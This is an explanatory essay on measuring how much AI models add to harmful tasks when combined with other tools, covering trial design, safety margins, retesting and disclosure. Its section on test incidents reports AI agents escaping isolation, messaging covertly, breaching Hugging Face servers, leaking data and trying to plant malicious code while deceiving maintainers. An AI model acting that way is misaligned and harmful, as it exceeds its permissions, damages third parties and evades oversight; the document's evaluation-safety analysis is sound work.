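A two-by-two trial compares people who have the model, the tool, both, or neither, so it can measure the interaction between the model and the tool. It shows whether a result for the model alone also applies to people who have the tool. Testing with a declared set of tools can't show this.

Suppose every group has n people and the same variance in results, σ². Each group's average then has a variance of σ²/n. An uplift is the difference between two averages, so its variance is 2σ²/n. The trial produces two uplifts, one with the tool and one without. Their average is the model's main effect, and the difference between them is the interaction.

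Variance of the main effect = (2σ²/n + 2σ²/n) ÷ 4 = σ²/n

Variance of the interaction = 2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n

The interaction estimate therefore has four times the variance of the main effect estimate. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of participants, so evaluators need four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect. If the interaction is only half as large as the main effect, they need sixteen times as many to have the same chance of detecting it.

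These multiples matter because trials with people are already expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose 10 per cent of people finish a task with both the model and the tool, and 5 per cent finish in each of the other groups. Detecting that 5-point interaction at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 4,800 people. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and at that rate this one would cost about $60 million. Detecting an average effect of 5 points, with similar success rates, would take about 1,200 people and $15 million. Some costs are fixed, so a large trial would probably cost less per person, but measuring the interaction would still cost far more than measuring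 the average effect.

Evaluators often don't need to measure the interaction between the tool and the model. If a threshold concerns people who already have the tool, a trial can give everyone the tool and vary only access to the model. This measures the model's uplift for those people as precisely as a four-group trial of the same size measures the model's main effect. It therefore makes sense to save the two-by-two design for common tools that could plausibly change the model's value a great deal.

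The design also handles only one tool at a time. To cover more, evaluators could give each participant a random half of the tools and estimate each tool's average effect. This works well if the tools mostly act separately or in pairs. But if success requires four particular tools together, only one participant in sixteen will have all four, and the average effects may be too small to reveal the danger.

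Testing many tools also produces false alarms. An evaluator who tests twenty useless tools at the 5 per cent level should expect one of them to look effective by chance. Standard statistical corrections reduce this problem because they require stronger evidence for each tool, but they also make real dangers easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues advise evaluators to report both the corrected and uncorrected results. A second trial of only the tools that looked effective could then separate real effects from chance results.

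If evaluators find no effect in a trial, they still need to show that the trial could have detected one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which evaluators decide beforehand how large an effect they could tolerate and conclude that the model is safe only if the data rule out anything larger. By that standard, the laboratory trial could support a claim that models added less than 15 percentage points, but not that they added less than 5.

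Even a very large trial has to use a safe task in place of the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on the safe task predicts performance on similar tasks. Their example of a sufficient result is a prediction that explains more than a quarter of the variation, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained.

### Finding the limiting step

A bottleneck assessment reduces the number of combinations to test by concentrating on tools that could help with the hardest step. For example, if a car repair needs a part that is out of production, better spanners hardly help, but a workshop that can copy the part helps a great deal. The assessment mainly requires specialists' time, which costs much less than a large trial.

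The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that reserves the most demanding tests for the models that need them. A developer first compares a new model with earlier ones. If that comparison can't rule out danger, the developer checks whether the model removes a known bottleneck. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can use safe tasks to simulate large parts of the harmful scenario end to end. A simulation doesn't depend on specialists having picked the right bottleneck, but it takes more people and time.

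Specialists can pick the wrong step. In the laboratory trial, Rodriguez and colleagues found that many participants had started with a bad plan, although manual work had seemed to be the obstacle. An evaluator who had tested only tools for manual work would have missed the most useful addition, better advice. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a model with a new kind of ability, such as a new way of helping with laboratory work, may deserve a thorough assessment even if its general scores are below those of the best models.

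### Leaving a margin

A safety margin means applying safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, to allow for tools that nobody has tested with it. This requires no extra tests, but legitimate users may have to wait longer for the model or accept more restrictions than the model needs.

The argument for a margin is that a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several. To cover the first-attempt result, a margin would have needed to allow for a fourteenfold improvement.

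Barnett and Thiergart also explain how a margin can fail. Models may cross the whole margin between one round of tests and the next, or the milder ability that should serve as a warning may appear at the same time as the dangerous one.

A new tool can also remove the warning period. In the car example, a developer that planned to introduce safeguards when the chance of success reached 0.25, half the threshold, would get no warning, because spanners raise the chance from 0.16 to 0.64 in one step.

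The margin should also depend on who can modify the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse evaluation is reliable only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and permission to retrain it. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, attackers get the same advantages and may have much more time. A model with public weights therefore needs a wider margin than one that stays on the developer's computers.

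### When to test again

Results become outdated when tools improve or become cheaper. Retesting corrects this, but repeating a months-long trial for every new product isn't practical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores. A developer could then predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run another trial when the prediction passed a limit or as an occasional check.

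This approach needs many comparable past trials, and few exist. It would also miss the effect of a new tool unless evaluators reran the benchmarks with it. Automated reruns are fairly cheap, and AISI has released software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. But reruns can't replace the comparison group of people who have the tool but no model.

Evaluators can also calculate in advance how good a new tool would need to be. In the car example, it would need to give owners a 62.5 per cent chance of fitting the part. The developer could record that figure and retest when an affordable tool gets typical owners close to it. The calculation takes very little effort, but it depends on a correct list of steps, and someone has to watch the market for new tools.

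Evaluators also need to track other AI models. In 2026, AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A comparison with publicly available AI can therefore become outdated within half a year, even if the tested model doesn't change.

A retest is useful only if someone can act on the result. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, but potential victims who learn of a worrying result can still prepare.

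### Learning from real misuse

Investigations of real misuse can reveal combinations of tools that evaluators never thought of. They also give some information about how many people attempt misuse, which no capability test can measure. The Frontier Model Forum expects that observing how earlier models are used will improve later assessments.

This evidence requires monitoring and skilled investigators, and it arrives only after someone has attempted harm. It also overrepresents careless people, because careful ones are harder to catch. A developer may see a suspicious conversation without learning what the person did next, and it can't see any use of a model running on someone else's computer. The cases also have no comparison group. They are therefore much better for choosing which tools to include in the next trial than for estimating uplift. A lack of known cases is also little reason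 to think a model is safe.

### Can enough tools make any model look dangerous?

The main objection to testing with tools is that evaluators could keep adding them until any model crossed the threshold. A weak model with expert helpers, an expensive workshop and unlimited time might complete almost any task, but mostly because of the helpers and the workshop.

Giving the comparison group the same tools answers much of this objection. If that group also has the helpers and workshop, it will succeed too, and the uplift from the model will be close to zero. Adding tools can keep raising overall success, but eventually the model adds less to it.

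Evaluators could still search for whichever set of tools made the model look most useful, but a fixed budget limits that search. Evaluators would name an actor, such as a novice working alone or a small team with technical training, and state how much money, time and skilled help that actor could obtain. Both groups would get the same budget, and each could spend it however suited it best.

Giving people the same money can produce a different result from giving them the same tools. Suppose the model and the spanners cost $50 each. The electronic reader diagnoses faults as well as the model does, and makes the same mistakes. An owner without the model can buy the reader instead if they can afford it:

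| Owner's budget | Price of the reader | Best chance of a repair with the model | Best chance without the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $100 | $150 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| $200 | $150 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

A trial that gave both groups spanners would measure an uplift of 0.48 in all three cases. Fixing the budget shows that the model matters only to an owner who can't afford the reader. Evaluators should not assume the richest possible user, because a larger budget can reduce the uplift.

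If evaluators give participants a budget and let them choose their own tools, some purchases will be bad, which is realistic but makes the data noisier. If specialists choose for them, the trial may overstate what a novice would manage. A budget also doesn't reflect some important obstacles to getting tools, such as the risk of attracting attention.

Choosing which actor and budget to test takes judgement. A novice with $1,000 and a team with $1 million may get very different uplift from the same model, and no experiment can determine which of them a threshold should protect against. Evaluators also have to decide how much uplift is tolerable and whether a rare but capable actor matters more than thousands of weak ones. They should make all these choices before they see any results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the people who assess a model and those who develop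 it, which would also make it harder to pick a budget to get a convenient result.

Governments that make testing compulsory will face the same choice. Britain has not done so, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that any such law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, network access and permission to act. A law that covered only the model would be easier to apply, but would leave out much of what determines the risk.

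### When the test itself causes harm

Realistic tests can be dangerous. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against real systems or people during tests, although nobody had told them to.

The agents in OpenAI's July tests were supposed to have no internet access, and most had no permission to communicate with one another. They still reached the internet, and according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

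The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring program would accept, but they kept going because they had read online about a stricter version.

It also undermined the test as a measurement. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and computing power, and OpenAI concluded that this took them well beyond what one agent might have achieved. The evaluation had become an uncontrolled test of composition, so an agent's score may be a poor measure of what it could do alone.

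OpenAI had chances to prevent the breach. An internal team had noticed the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

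The tests also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. When the company later ran the model in the ordinary ChatGPT scaffold with the usual instructions, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Evaluators often remove protections to measure a model's capabilities, but this may also change what the model tries to do.

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, so that one failure should no longer give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. It now requires monitoring whenever tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training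 run on hold for longer. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

AISI's incident happened in the same month, but the agents didn't need to escape to reach the internet. The institute had given them access because a real attacker would have it, and had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

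AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It is unclear how well the agents could tell that their targets were real. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by the intended route, and none had explicit limits on how to use the internet. But some misbehaved even with correct instructions.

The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation could resume. By then AISI had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and changed the design of its tests. It now also checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route.

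A simple mistake can have similar results. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular that was supposed to have no internet connection but was misconfigured. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, which the model attacked. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when testers should stop, and whom they must notify.

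These reforms make tests safer but somewhat less realistic. An agent that can reach only an approved list of websites may look less capable than one with full internet access. Evaluators can recover some realism by simulating networks and people. In September, AISI used simulations to study the kind of attack that its agents had attempted in July, and found that GPT-6 Astra made such attempts more often than earlier OpenAI models. Where no safe simulation exists, evaluators should list the tools they withheld and widen the safety margin to allow for them.

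METR and the research organisation Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, and Axios reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Developers also need to reduce models' tendency to cheat or persist with impossible tasks, because evaluators can't foresee every way around a barrier.

### Putting the safeguard on the tool

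Controlling the complementary tool is sometimes better than controlling the model. This works best when a harmful task requires the tool, only a few suppliers sell it, and most people never need it.

DNA synthesis screening is a good example. Some companies that make DNA to order for researchers screen orders before filling them. They compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily. Screening protects against misuse whichever AI model the customer consulted, if any. It has little effect on the many people who ask a model about biology and never order DNA.

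Cyberattacks are different, because the complements are often ordinary computers, software and internet connections. Restricting those would inconvenience almost everyone. If a capable model is the scarce part and its developer can monitor how people use it, the safeguard should be on the model. That safeguard becomes less effective as models with similar abilities and downloadable weights appear, and protecting potential victims then matters more.

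A control on a tool lowers the risk by making one step less likely to succeed. Suppose parts dealers refuse 95 per cent of car owners. For an owner with spanners, the model's uplift falls from 0.48 to 0.024, as it did when the part was scarce. But if an owner can try ten dealers who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is about 40 per cent, and the uplift rises to about 0.19. The same refusal rule therefore protects much better when dealers tell each other whom they have refused.

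A developer should therefore base any allowance on evidence of how well the control works against the actor the threshold covers, not just on whether a rule exists. The developer of a model used by novices might reasonably rely partly on DNA screening if nearly all suppliers take part. A state that can make its own DNA doesn't depend on those suppliers, so a developer should make no allowance for screening in a threshold about states.

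Leaving the capability threshold unchanged is also safer. The developer can count the control as one of the safeguards required for a model above the threshold, and commit to adding others if the control lapses. If the developer raised the threshold instead, a model might not be flagged, and nobody would have a reason to check whether suppliers were still screening.

AI could also weaken some controls by replacing the controlled tool. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only some details of how their tools work, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If an agent can, restricting access to the original tool is much less effective, and evaluators need to count the agent as a substitute for that tool.

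Users can sometimes also undo controls built into downloadable software. In October 2026, AISI reported on AI models of proteins whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This safeguard was effective but might not last, because users might restore the missing abilities with further training. A supplier of physical goods can keep checking every order, but a developer may be unable to make a tool safer once people have downloaded it.

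### What to publish and what to withhold

Outsiders need to know what a test assumed, but a full account of a dangerous combination could help someone repeat it. The solution is to publish the assumptions and results, and let trusted reviewers check the methods in private:

| Subject | Publish | Restrict to trusted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Skill, money, time and help assumed | Details of a specific plot |
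| Tools | General kinds, date, total cost and any tools withheld | The exact combination, if it is dangerous |
| Model | Version, token budget, general type of scaffold and filters removed | Instructions that bring out dangerous behaviour |
| Results | Success rate, number of people and uncertainty for every group | Records of successful dangerous work |
| Bottleneck | Whether one remains | The exact step and what would remove it |
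| Retesting | Expiry date and general triggers | Triggers that point to a dangerous tool |
| Incidents | Consequences, missing safeguards and reforms | Methods and unrepaired flaws |

Success rates for each group are more useful than a single ratio, like the one AISI published for laboratory instructions, because readers can calculate both relative and absolute uplift from the rates.

Private review also has to begin before the trial, or evaluators could change the plan after seeing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes keep confidential registers of planned trials. Independent specialists would review each plan before data collection began, and approved auditors could later compare the plan with the published result.

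METR wants companies to systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the causes of the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and AISI says it intends to have METR review its own investigation.

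Secrecy can go too far, because if governments publish nothing, outsiders have to rely on developers to say which tools a test included. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told the US government body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Any halt seems to have been incomplete, because AISI and its American counterpart have since released a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.
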